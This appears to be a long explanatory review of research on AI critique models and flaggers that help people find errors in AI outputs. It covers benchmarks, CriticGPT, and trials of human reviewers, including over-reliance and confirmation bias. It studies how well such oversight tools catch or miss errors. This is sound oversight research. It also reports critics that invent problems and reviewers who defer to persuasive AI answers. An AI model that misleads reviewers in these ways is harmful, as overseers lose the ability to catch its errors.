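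| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The top flag must mark the exact step | Miss |
| The top flag must be within five steps | Hit |
| Any of the top three flags must mark the exact step | Hit |
| Precision, counting exact steps only | 1/3 |
| Precision, counting flags within five steps | 2/3 |

The right scoring rule depends on how the reviewer will use the flags. If she will read only the top flagged step, it has to be the exact one, but a near miss may be enough if she will also read a few steps either side. However, looser rules also count more random guesses as correct. A random guess is exactly right 1% of the time and within five steps of the error 11% of the time.

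Some tests check only whether a flagger identifies which of several cooperating agents made the mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that this is a coarser measure, because an agent may act many times in one run. A flagger can name the right agent but the wrong step. For this or a similar reason, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports separate scores for naming the right agent, the exact step, and a step within a fixed distance of it.

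Even under a strict rule, a flagger can score well without reading anything. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) collects records of AI systems doing scientific tasks. In the 116 runs that contained an error, the first error was at the first step 68.1% of the time, partly because of how the test software was set up. Always flagging the first step therefore scores 68.1%, while a random guess scores about 7%. A flagger that scored 70% on this task would do far better than a random guess but barely better than always flagging the first step.

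If the flag comes with a comment, researchers must also decide whether the comment has to be right. In the refund program, a critique model might quote the line with the wrong tax rate but attach a comment about an unclear variable name. The engineer might then notice the misplaced decimal point, or she might rename the variable and move on.

### Planted errors in research papers

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools that read a research paper and write comments, each attached to a quoted passage. They counted a flag as a hit only if both its location and its comment were correct.

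The benchmark contains 3,365 errors planted in 74 papers from eight fields, with a median of 46 per paper. Software picked out equations, proofs and paragraphs where an error could be inserted, one language model wrote faulty versions, and another rejected those that were only typos or not clearly wrong. The errors ranged from a flipped sign to flawed reasoning, such as a proof that covers only positive numbers but claims a result for all numbers.

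A comment counts as a hit only if its quotation and the planted text overlap by at least 75% and a language model judges that the comment identifies the planted error. Changing the overlap threshold made little difference in a check on 58 errors, where 50% gave 27 hits, 75% gave 25, and 100% gave 23.

The best system was OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, which caught 71.6% of the errors in a subset of 24 papers (95% interval roughly 66% to 77%). It reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, so it can detect when a symbol contradicts a definition several sections earlier. The same model caught 59.8% when it read the whole paper with a single prompt. The summary raised recall from 67.0% to 83.3% for false claims, but only from 45.8% to 47.3% for errors inside equations. A reviewer who read only the flagged passages would therefore miss more than half of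 the wrong signs, indices and numbers. Nguyen and colleagues ran all the models without extended reasoning, which might improve the results.

One of the researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous, so even a perfect flagger might score below 100%. But a language model wrote the errors, and they may be kinds that language models detect easily, which would raise the score.

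Different models also caught different errors. Together, the six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran in OpenAIReview caught 83.3% of the errors. In the worked example of the previous section, using flags alone beat whole-output review when recall was above 67%. The combined flags' recall is well above that threshold and GPT-5.5's is just above it, although the threshold would differ for another reviewer.

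Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision, so it is unknown how many false flags the combination adds. A flag on a passage they did not alter may point to a flaw that was already in the paper. Their counts of flagged paragraphs give a rough idea of the extra reading. On average, GPT-5.5 flagged at least 16 paragraphs per test paper, and the other models added at least five more. Some of the added paragraphs contain real errors, but the counts do not show how many.

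Recall on its own also favours tools that comment a lot. Reviewer3, a commercial tool that writes only a few high-priority comments, scored 26.5%, though its users may still prefer it. When Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, users downvoted 283 comments. A language model classed 109 of those as false positives, the most common reason for a downvote. Only 2.5% of all comments received any vote, so the votes can't be used to calculate precision either.

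### Figures that contradict the text

A figure that contradicts the text is a cross-span error, a kind that is much harder for flaggers to detect. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 31 complete manuscripts in which human peer reviewers had already found such a conflict. In one, the caption describes the third of three setups as taking text as input, but the diagram shows it taking a photograph. The models received a request to review the paper, with no hint that anything was wrong.

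Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure but only 3.3% identified the contradiction, according to two grader models. Counting every mention of the flawed figure as a hit would make the score about 18 times as high. A mention is also weak evidence that the reviewer suspected a flaw. In a comparison with the nearest figure or table that had no documented flaw, reviews mentioned the flawed figure 57.9% of the time and the other one 53.6%.

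In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues changed what the models were told, with 186 reviews for each version:

| What the model received | Reviews that identified the contradiction |
|---|---|
| The paper alone | 4.3% |
| The paper and an instruction to check for contradictions | 7.0% |
| The paper and the name of the figure, without saying it was flawed | 20.4% |
| The paper and its own shortlist of three figures or tables to check | 4.8% |

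Naming the figure helped, but the gain from the general instruction was too small to distinguish from noise. This fits the earlier point about pairs of spans, since knowing one span in the pair cuts the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 99.

The models were poor at choosing the figure themselves. Zhang and colleagues asked them to rank the figures and tables most central to the paper's claims. The flawed one was in the top three in 34.4% of runs and in the top five in 57.5%. Ranking the figures by how likely each was to contradict the text might have worked better, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

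About four in five reviews still missed the contradiction when the figure was named, so locating the flawed element is only part of the difficulty. For 14 manuscripts, Zhang and colleagues supplied the flawed element next to the sentence it contradicted, and only 15.5% of reviews identified the conflict.

All these percentages are probably too high. Two of the researchers checked a sample of reviews that the graders had accepted, and both confirmed only 10 of the 19 they could decide. They did not check the separate run, so the comparison between versions assumes that the graders were about equally lenient with each. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 37 of the 47 accepted reviews in the first run. Only models took part, so the gain from naming the figure is evidence of how a flagger might improve, but a human reviewer might gain more or less from the same hint.

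### Facts missing from clinical notes

The refund program's missing approval step showed why omissions are hard to flag. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes that AI systems draft from recorded consultations. They listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the note until it matched the list, and then made flawed copies. The copies they tested included 293 with one fact removed, such as an allergy, and 202 with something added or altered. A language model then read the transcript and a note and looked for problems.

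The first measure is how often the model scores the flawed copy below the good note, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. Across eight versions of the prompt and scoring method, the models reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In practice the model has no good copy to compare with, so it has to decide whether to flag a single note. One version flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32.1% of the complete ones.

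Fox and colleagues tried to improve the flagging by telling the model to check for completeness, asking for a score instead of a yes or no, combining eight answers, rewording the prompt, and letting an optimisation program rewrite it. Most of these changes raised or lowered detection and false alarms together. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without adding false alarms, but the false-alarm rate was already 12.1%.

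It worked better to have the model list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" is a much easier question than "Is anything missing?" Fox and colleagues built two flaggers this way:

| Flagger | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps, flags a note if a critical fact is missing | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
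| One long prompt with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

Both the single prompt and the multi-step flagger still miss most omissions. They do especially badly when the omitted fact still appears elsewhere in the note, for example when an examination finding is missing from the examination section but the conclusion refers to it. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases and the multi-step flagger caught none.

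Precision on a benchmark can also mislead, because it depends on how common errors are. The multi-step flagger flagged 72 notes with an omission and 3 complete ones, a precision of 96%, but nearly three quarters of the notes in that comparison had an omission. If only 100 of 1,000 notes in a clinic had one, the same rates would give about 25 correct flags and 24 false ones. Precision would fall to about 50% because the clinic has far more complete notes that could be flagged by mistake. Thresholds may not carry over either. When Fox and colleagues tried the single prompt on notes from commercial products, they had to reset its threshold before it was usable.

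Fox and colleagues did not test how many omissions physicians would find in the same notes. Instead they cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They treat the comparison as only indicative because the task and the texts were different. If this holds for clinical notes, a physician who reads the whole note would be most useful for finding omissions, which flags miss most often, though she would still miss many of them.

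### The faulty step in a long transcript

When an AI agent fails after hundreds of steps, a reviewer wants to know where it first went wrong. For their LongRCA benchmark, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from five sources that included travel planning and software engineering. Human annotators marked the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. The best method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found that exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. With more capable models, the same method still missed the exact step in most runs. On a sample of 200 runs, it found the step in 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

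The annotators often disagreed too. When two of them marked the same run independently, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements and removed unclear runs, so the final answers are more reliable than the annotators' initial choices. Still, some flagged steps that were scored as wrong may be ones a competent person would also have picked.

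Methods that do well on short transcripts can fail on long ones. *FALAT* (2026) introduced a method that traces how each decision depends on earlier ones, and reported 46.0% exact accuracy on one set of agent transcripts and 29.1% on another. The method scored 2.8% on LongRCA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Within LongRCA, all six methods that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse on every group of longer runs than on the shortest group. But the best method's accuracy rose from 18.6% to 23.6% between the two longest groups. The groups also differ in the kinds of task they contain, so length may not be the cause.

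Errors that spread through later steps cause a separate problem. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step that looks wrong may only be where an earlier mistake becomes visible, in which case checking each step by itself would flag the wrong place. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a gap consistent with this in *AgentProcessBench*. Their best model labelled 81.6% of individual steps correctly as helpful, neutral or harmful, but got the first error right in only 65.8% of runs, a figure that includes runs it correctly judged to have no error.

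False flags can spread in the same way. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that flags a reasoning step if it depends on an earlier flagged one. In one solution, the tool wrongly marked a statement about sums of consecutive integers as false, which led to a run of 18 flagged steps. Overall, 44.48% of its false positives had spread from an earlier flag. Such a tool has poor precision when every flagged step is counted separately. But if it shows which flags depend on which, a reviewer can dismiss all 18 by checking one statement.

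In LongRCA, the correct answer for each run is a single step. That works for the hotel price, which was already wrong when the agents recorded it. The mismatch between seconds and milliseconds fits less well, because it involves two functions and the annotator would have to pick one. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a flagger can find cross-span errors.

None of these benchmarks includes a person who works from the flags, so they estimate r but not how many errors a reviewer recognises in flagged text (d_f) and in the rest (d_u). An engineer may dismiss a correct flag because the seven before it were false, or believe a mistaken comment because it sounds confident. If step 43 of the travel plan is flagged, she may trace the wrong total back to step 40, or she may only correct the total. She could even find more errors with a lower-recall flagger if its comments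 were quicker to check and left her more time for the unflagged steps.

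## Experiments in which reviewers receive a model's written critique

Measuring d_f and d_u requires human reviewers. In the experiments below, people received a critique model's comments along with the output, and researchers usually compared their results with those of people who had no help.

### Flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI. Paid labelers received a text a few pages long, a question about it (for instance, what causes the tension in a story) and an answer in the form of a summary up to a paragraph long. They had to list every flaw they could find in the summary, with no time limit. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, and could click on one to copy it into their list and edit it.

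A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others. For a third group, people deliberately wrote summaries with a flaw that was hard to spot, and later checked whether the labelers had found it. Labelers who saw the model's critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The writers of these summaries accepted 71% of the critiques from labelers with help as valid and 73% from labelers without, so the help did not just lead labelers to list more false complaints.

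Across all three kinds of summary, labelers listed about 50% more flaws with help. An earlier run also compared four critiques with eight:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws listed per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

The differences in how long labelers took with and without critiques are within the margin of error, but labelers listed more flaws when they had critiques. They listed about one flaw every 4.8 minutes with eight critiques, compared with one every 8.5 minutes without any.

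Saunders and colleagues also tested what highlighting adds to a written critique. When labelers could click a critique to highlight the passage it quoted, they saved a little under a minute per summary but did not find more flaws. Simple software that highlighted the longest run of words shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much time. In this task, the critiques helped labelers find flaws, while highlighting only helped them reach the relevant passage faster. No labelers received highlights without critiques, so the experiment doesn't show what highlights would do alone.

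Most of the model's critiques pointed out something the summary had left out. A short summary leaves out most of its source, so a critique model can always name an omission, and the labeler decides whether it matters. Omissions were hard to flag in the clinical notes in the previous section because a missing allergy is much harder to notice in an otherwise complete note.

The experiment is dated. Its models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, and their critiques were helpful less often than those written by people. The task was also easy enough for a person to do in about ten minutes. The benefit was weaker when labelers chose the better of two summaries, which is closer to a decision to approve or reject. Human-written critiques measurably improved the labelers' choices, but the gains from model-written critiques were within the noise.

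### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of code instead of summaries. ChatGPT's training depended on contractors who rated its answers, but the contractors were missing bugs. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, was meant to help them find those bugs.

To begin training the critique model, a contractor took a program written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if she had caught it in a code review. In one example, a function is supposed to create several empty lists. The contractor changed it to create one list and refer to it several times, so an item added to one list appears in all of them. The code still looks correct and prints the right result at first.

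Contractors could run an existing critique model on the altered code, and were told to plant bugs that the model missed in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. It also made them harder and more severe than ChatGPT's usual bugs.

The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one assembled from her own description of the bug. She scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. The planted bug gave her a definite error to check for. When the code had no planted bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critic models trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

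OpenAI used these scores to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly a contractor would rate a critique. It then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques with higher predicted ratings. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without this training would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs, though they call the extrapolation naive.

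The training also made the critic cautious. It wrote fewer false comments, but on bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. A search procedure made up for this when the critic was used:

1. The software makes the critic start a comment by quoting a passage, and generates four versions.
2. It keeps the two versions with the highest reward scores, and makes the critic add another quotation and comment to each, even if it would otherwise have stopped.
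3. It generates four continuations of each, keeps the best two again, and repeats. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques.
4. It chooses the candidate with the highest value of reward score + length modifier × number of highlights.

The length modifier is the bonus per highlighted passage described earlier. Suppose three of the 28 candidates are a short critique, a medium one and a long one:

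| Critique | Reward score | Highlights | Total, modifier 0.1 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.8 | 2 | **2.0** | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 1.5 | 4 | 1.9 | **2.3** | 3.1 |
| Long | 0.6 | 7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | **3.4** |

The medium critique scores 0.3 less than the short one but has two more highlights, so it ranks first once the modifier, the value given to each highlight, exceeds 0.15. The long critique ranks first once the modifier exceeds 0.3. The modifier therefore sets how much predicted quality OpenAI will give up for one more highlight. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave between two and five highlights on average, and used the one that gave four for most of their results.

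Critiques with more highlights caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. How much these harm a review depends on how well the reviewer can recognise them, and the experiments did not determine how many highlights are best for reviewers.

### What the contractors did with the critiques

For the human trial, McAleese and colleagues used contractors who reported a median of five years' Python experience. The contractors could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. Some started with an empty form, while others received a review pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments.

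Contractors given a pre-filled review often kept comments unchanged or deleted them. They less often reworded comments or added their own.

Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing where each one came from. They rated critiques as comprehensive far more often when the reviewer had CriticGPT's help than when she worked alone. But the assisted critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The reviewers improved on CriticGPT by removing false comments, so the assisted critiques contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided reviewers.

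The judges also said which critique they preferred overall. On bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, the results were:

| Comparison | Share who preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone or an unaided contractor | 62.8% |
| A contractor with CriticGPT or an unaided contractor | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 3 percentage points, so CriticGPT's critiques did about as well against unaided contractors as the assisted reviews did. There is no sign in these figures that judges preferred a critique because a human had edited it. The gap was wider on planted bugs, where judges preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

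The 63% figure is easy to misread because it belongs to two comparisons. In OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), it is the rate at which trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. The announcement also says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", but this is also a rate of preference between written critiques, not an increase in the number of bugs found.

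The natural bugs also do not represent everything that ChatGPT got wrong. They came from answers in which an earlier contractor had noticed a clear problem, so they exclude bugs that everyone overlooks. They were easier to catch than the planted bugs, which probably helped the unaided contractors.

McAleese and colleagues think the unaided contractors did poorly mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Some also didn't know the software library, and some of the bugs were hard. If short reviews were the main reason, anything that makes a reviewer keep looking, such as a checklist, might provide part of the benefit. The trial had no comparison group to test this.

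### Answers that reviewers had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers that the first had rated flawless.

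Part of the gap comes from selection, because contractors with critiques saw only the answers in which CriticGPT had reported problems. Suppose it reported problems in half of all answers rated flawless, and that half included every poor one. An unaided reviewer who would find problems in 6% of all the answers would then find them in 12% of the selected half. The critiques would have doubled her rate to 24%, and selection would account for the rest of the fourfold difference. Contractors may also be more willing to mark an answer down after reading that it has a serious problem. Even so, the result supports a modest use of critique models: deciding which approved outputs deserve a second look.

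### Choosing the correct program

Most of the study judged critiques by how other contractors rated them. The appendix describes a stricter test, in which contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem and had 20 minutes to say which one passed all the tests, without running the code. Receiving critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them.

The test put the critic at a disadvantage. McAleese and colleagues had to generate many solutions to each problem to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but they gave contractors only one critique per solution, from an early critic without the search. The wrong solutions that remained contained bugs that this critic couldn't spot. The result is therefore mainly about a flagger with low recall on the errors that mattered. But like the choice between summaries, it shows that people can write fuller critiques with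 a model's help without making better decisions.

### Whether the reviewers neglected what had no comment

The study doesn't show whether critiques save time. The median of 50 minutes is the only figure for how long reviews took, and neither the main text nor the appendix compares reviewers with and without help. (Tufano and colleagues did record time in their experiment with professional code reviewers, the subject of the next section.)

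The code was also short. The altered programs in the training data averaged 396 tokens, or roughly 40 lines, and 95% were under 660 tokens. A reviewer can read 40 lines several times in 50 minutes, so she has little need to choose which parts to read closely, unlike the engineer with 1,200 lines of refund code and one hour. McAleese and colleagues write that real bugs can be spread over many lines and that they did not investigate this case. OpenAI also lists these "dispersed errors" as a problem for the future. The trial therefore provides little evidence about cross-span errors such as the currency mismatch.

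The contractors' rare additions are harder to interpret. They may have stopped looking for problems once they had a draft that seemed finished, or CriticGPT may have left them few to find.

When a critic is good, reviewers should be expected to add few comments of their own, whether or not they read less carefully with its help. Suppose ten programs contain one bug each, and an unaided reviewer would find four of the ten. The critic comments on eight, which leaves two. If those two are as easy for the reviewer to find as the others, she will find 0.8 bugs on average when she reads as carefully as ever, and 0.4 when she reads half as carefully. Either way, she adds a comment in fewer than one review in ten.

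Assisted reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but this doesn't show whether reviewers neglected code that CriticGPT hadn't flagged. A careful reviewer who found 0.8 more bugs on average but wrongly deleted one in ten of the critic's eight correct comments would end up with eight bugs, the same number as the critic. To detect neglect, researchers would have to compare how often assisted and unaided reviewers found the bugs that the critic missed. McAleese and colleagues don't report this comparison.

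Testing whether reviewers neglect bugs that the critic missed would take many hours with ordinary samples of programs. In the example, unaided reviewers find such a bug in 8% of programs, and neglectful reviewers find one in 4%. To detect that difference with 80% power, a study would need about 550 reviews in each of the two groups, or about 920 hours of work at 50 minutes a review. If researchers used only programs with a bug that the critic had missed, the rates would be 40% and 20%, and about 80 reviews per group would be enough. OpenAI's contractors were already looking for bugs that the critic would miss when they planted bugs in programs.

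Labelers who reviewed summaries with a model's critiques listed about 15 flaws for every 10 that unaided labelers listed. They copied about 10 of the 15 from the critiques and wrote only about 5 themselves. They may have searched less, or the critiques may have mentioned about five flaws that they would have found anyway. If they did neglect anything, the critiques more than made up for it, because aided labelers still found more of the planted flaws than unaided labelers did.

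### Confirmation bias

A reviewer may also read less critically because she expects the output to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with people who knew that a model was usually but not always correct. The study is part of research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The two-choice questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Most participants had to judge the model's answers with little knowledge of these subjects.

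In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants began by reading two arguments from the model, one for each answer.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
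| Participants afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% |
| Participants afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The model's direct answers | 75% |

Participants did much better with the model than without it, but across both groups they averaged 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave. Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, it might help for a flagger to give the best case for a passage as well as the case against it.

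Participants rejected the model's wrong answer and chose the right one in 72 conversations. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. In another 20, the model simply switched to supporting the correct answer. Neither would help reviewers much when a model consistently defends a wrong answer.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they first read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. One group also received a list of points to check, written by the same model and marked high, medium or low priority. For a Lojban translation, one point might be to look up the exact meaning of the word for "cry". These lists are close to flags without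 comments, since they show the reader where to look without marking anything as wrong.

The lists made no significant difference. The group with them got 73% of answers right, compared with 74% for the group without. Among the first 67 participants, accuracy was slightly lower with the lists (72%) than without them (74%). The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who could earn $15 for every correct answer. The problem may have been the lists' low precision, as experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would send a layperson in a useful direction.

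Both groups again did no better than someone who accepted everything GPT-4 said, despite some 16 hours of research each. After searching the web, they were also more confident on average in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, with people who had read the answer taking any evidence for one of its claims as support for the whole. Part of the effect may instead arise because web pages are also misleading on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong, which would make even an unbiased reader more confident in the wrong answer.

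Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but ranged from 50% to 90%. Two of them beat all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the results fit the idea that seeing the model's answer moved everyone's score towards the model's own, raising the weakest researchers' scores and lowering the best researchers'. If the same is true of code review, a pre-filled review would be most useful to a junior engineer and might lead a senior one to miss some bugs that only she would have found.

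These results may not fully apply to experts. An engineer reviewing code in her own field may know things that the critic doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reexamined an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. They concluded that participants had probably answered the questions they knew and left the rest to the model. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. The questions also had only two possible answers, whereas a code reviewer can accept some comments and reject others.

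### Later trials with people

Several later studies suggest that the form of the help affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked whether sentences were factually correct, with help from an AI assistant. When they saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse than people without help on the cases the assistant got wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of the same risk with critiques, since a reviewer who gets the answer along with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it.

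Written critiques have an advantage over highlights because they explain the suspected fault, but a false explanation might also do more harm than a false highlight. OpenAI reports that its trainers sometimes made mistakes after reading about bugs that CriticGPT had invented.

*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the judgements of a system that uses three AI agents to assess videos of teaching, then measured how often experts noticed. Experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct judgements. They noticed 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives. Spotting an error also did little to change experts' own ratings, which they revised 21% of the time where the system was wrong and 17% where it was right. Recognising a bad flag and being willing to act on it are therefore separate, and a study that asks reviewers only whether they agree measures just the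 first.

In a trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI-written critique of a research paper gave it scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A shared critique may make reviewers more alike, but with only one paper and four people, the narrower spread could easily be chance. If the effect is real, it matters for teams that rely on a second reviewer, because two people who start from the same critique are likely to miss the same things.

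*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which teaching assistants received AI suggestions for feedback on students' work. The suggestions were not pre-filled, so the assistants chose which ones to include. Students who received this feedback made better revisions. In interviews, the assistants said that the suggestions made them more thorough, and that they could allow for the AI's mistakes because it was predictably too strict. But interviews are poor evidence of whether the assistants overlooked problems the AI didn't mention, because people can't report what they failed to notice. The obvious next experiment would give reviewers the same comments either as a finished draft or as a list to choose from, and count the errors they find that no comment mentions.

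### Critique models since 2024

CriticGPT read a question and a short answer. Newer critique systems work on whole documents, usually in several stages. For example, the review tool that Nguyen and colleagues tested keeps a running summary of the paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a system that the AI conference AAAI tried on its submissions, in which some stages each cover a single criterion. In their written comments, some people who received its reviews still complained of factual errors and misreadings.

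Some systems also gather new evidence before they comment. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that simulates plans for behavioural experiments with AI participants before criticising them. On the 14 questions that had critiques from the system, a version without simulation and human critics, the system's critiques received the best ratings. The version without simulation did no better than the humans. Four of the paper's authors gave the ratings, so the result needs independent confirmation. Still, running something is a natural way to find errors that no single passage reveals. For example, issuing a test refund of 10 euros would expose the currency mismatch, because 1,000 euros would leave the account.

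OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs by hand and suggested that models might do it next. To test the AAAI system, researchers automated the insertion of errors. They altered the source files of papers, kept an alteration only if the paper still compiled, and had a model judge whether each review identified the error. This method takes little labor to test a critic on long documents, but it involves no human reviewer.

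CriticGPT's catch rate is therefore too out of date to use as the r of a current system. The contractors' behaviour may have changed less, but a better critic changes the consequences of that behaviour. If a critic flags 90% of errors and a reviewer recognises 90% of those, she finds 81% of all errors even if she ignores everything else, compared with the 60% that the reviewer in the worked example finds unaided. She would then miss few errors by ignoring the unflagged text. But she would also have less reason to doubt the critic, and any errors it missed would go through unread.

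## An experiment with professional code reviewers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured how much time reviewers spend when they start from a model's comments, and reported enough to roughly estimate what they miss outside those comments. The CriticGPT trial had left both questions open. Participants in the 2024 study edited pre-filled reviews, as OpenAI's contractors did, but the programs were up to 528 lines long.

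### How the experiment worked

The 29 developers had an average of 11.4 years' programming experience, and 26 of them had taken part in code reviews before. All but one, who had gone back to university, were working professionals. They reviewed simple programs such as a maze generator, a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. Each of the six programs had a Java and a Python version, and the versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines.

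Tufano and colleagues planted 48 errors in these 12 versions, between one and seven in each. They call the errors "issues" because most don't make a program give wrong results. As in real code reviews, most made the code slower or harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or a comment that contradicts the code it describes. The rest were bugs, such as a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which need base 16.

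Each developer received three different programs, one under each of these conditions:

- **No flags.** The developer wrote a review from scratch.
- **ChatGPT review.** The developer started from comments that GPT-4 wrote in response to a one-sentence request for a detailed review.
- **Complete review.** The developer started from comments that named every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote these comments, had ChatGPT reword them, and told the developers that software had generated them.

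The complete review simulates a flagger with perfect recall and precision. In both conditions with flags, the code editor attached each comment to the lines it was about. Developers could keep, reword or delete these comments and add their own. Because some developers didn't finish all three reviews, Tufano and colleagues analysed 72 of the 96 reviews they received, so that each condition had 24 reviews of the same programs.

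### More comments, but no more of the planted issues

| | No flags | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review the developer received (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, issues the developer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
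| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |

ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from those reviews identified a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no flags.

They did report more issues in total. To find out how much the extra ones mattered, Tufano and colleagues asked two other developers to rate issues from 1 (the code could be approved anyway) to 3 (a showstopper). The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT named averaged 1.6. ChatGPT missed the base-8 bug, but in one low-rated comment it called a method's logic sound and suggested adding comments to explain it, although the code was already fairly clear.

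Tufano and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT reviews added only low-severity issues. These were clearly less severe than the planted issues, but not much less severe than the ones people added unprompted. The two raters also agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa of 0.315 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

The final reviews were also longer, averaging 28 sentences with ChatGPT's flags and 16 without flags, though they covered about as many lines of code. The programmer who wrote the code has to read the whole review, so flags can take up her time as well as the reviewer's.

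### What reviewers found outside the flags

Tufano and colleagues don't report how often reviewers found the planted issues that ChatGPT had missed, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests it wasn't often. ChatGPT identifies 42 out of 100 planted issues. If reviewers keep all 42 and finish with 50, they have found only 8 of the other 58, or 14%. Reviewers kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average, planted or not. If they also kept 89% of the 42, they found about 13 of the other 58, or 22%. Both rates are far below the 50% that unaided reviewers found overall.

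This calculation mixes a mean (42%) with a median (50%), so it could easily be off by ten percentage points. If the reviewers' mean was 55%, for example, the two estimates would rise to 22% and 30%.

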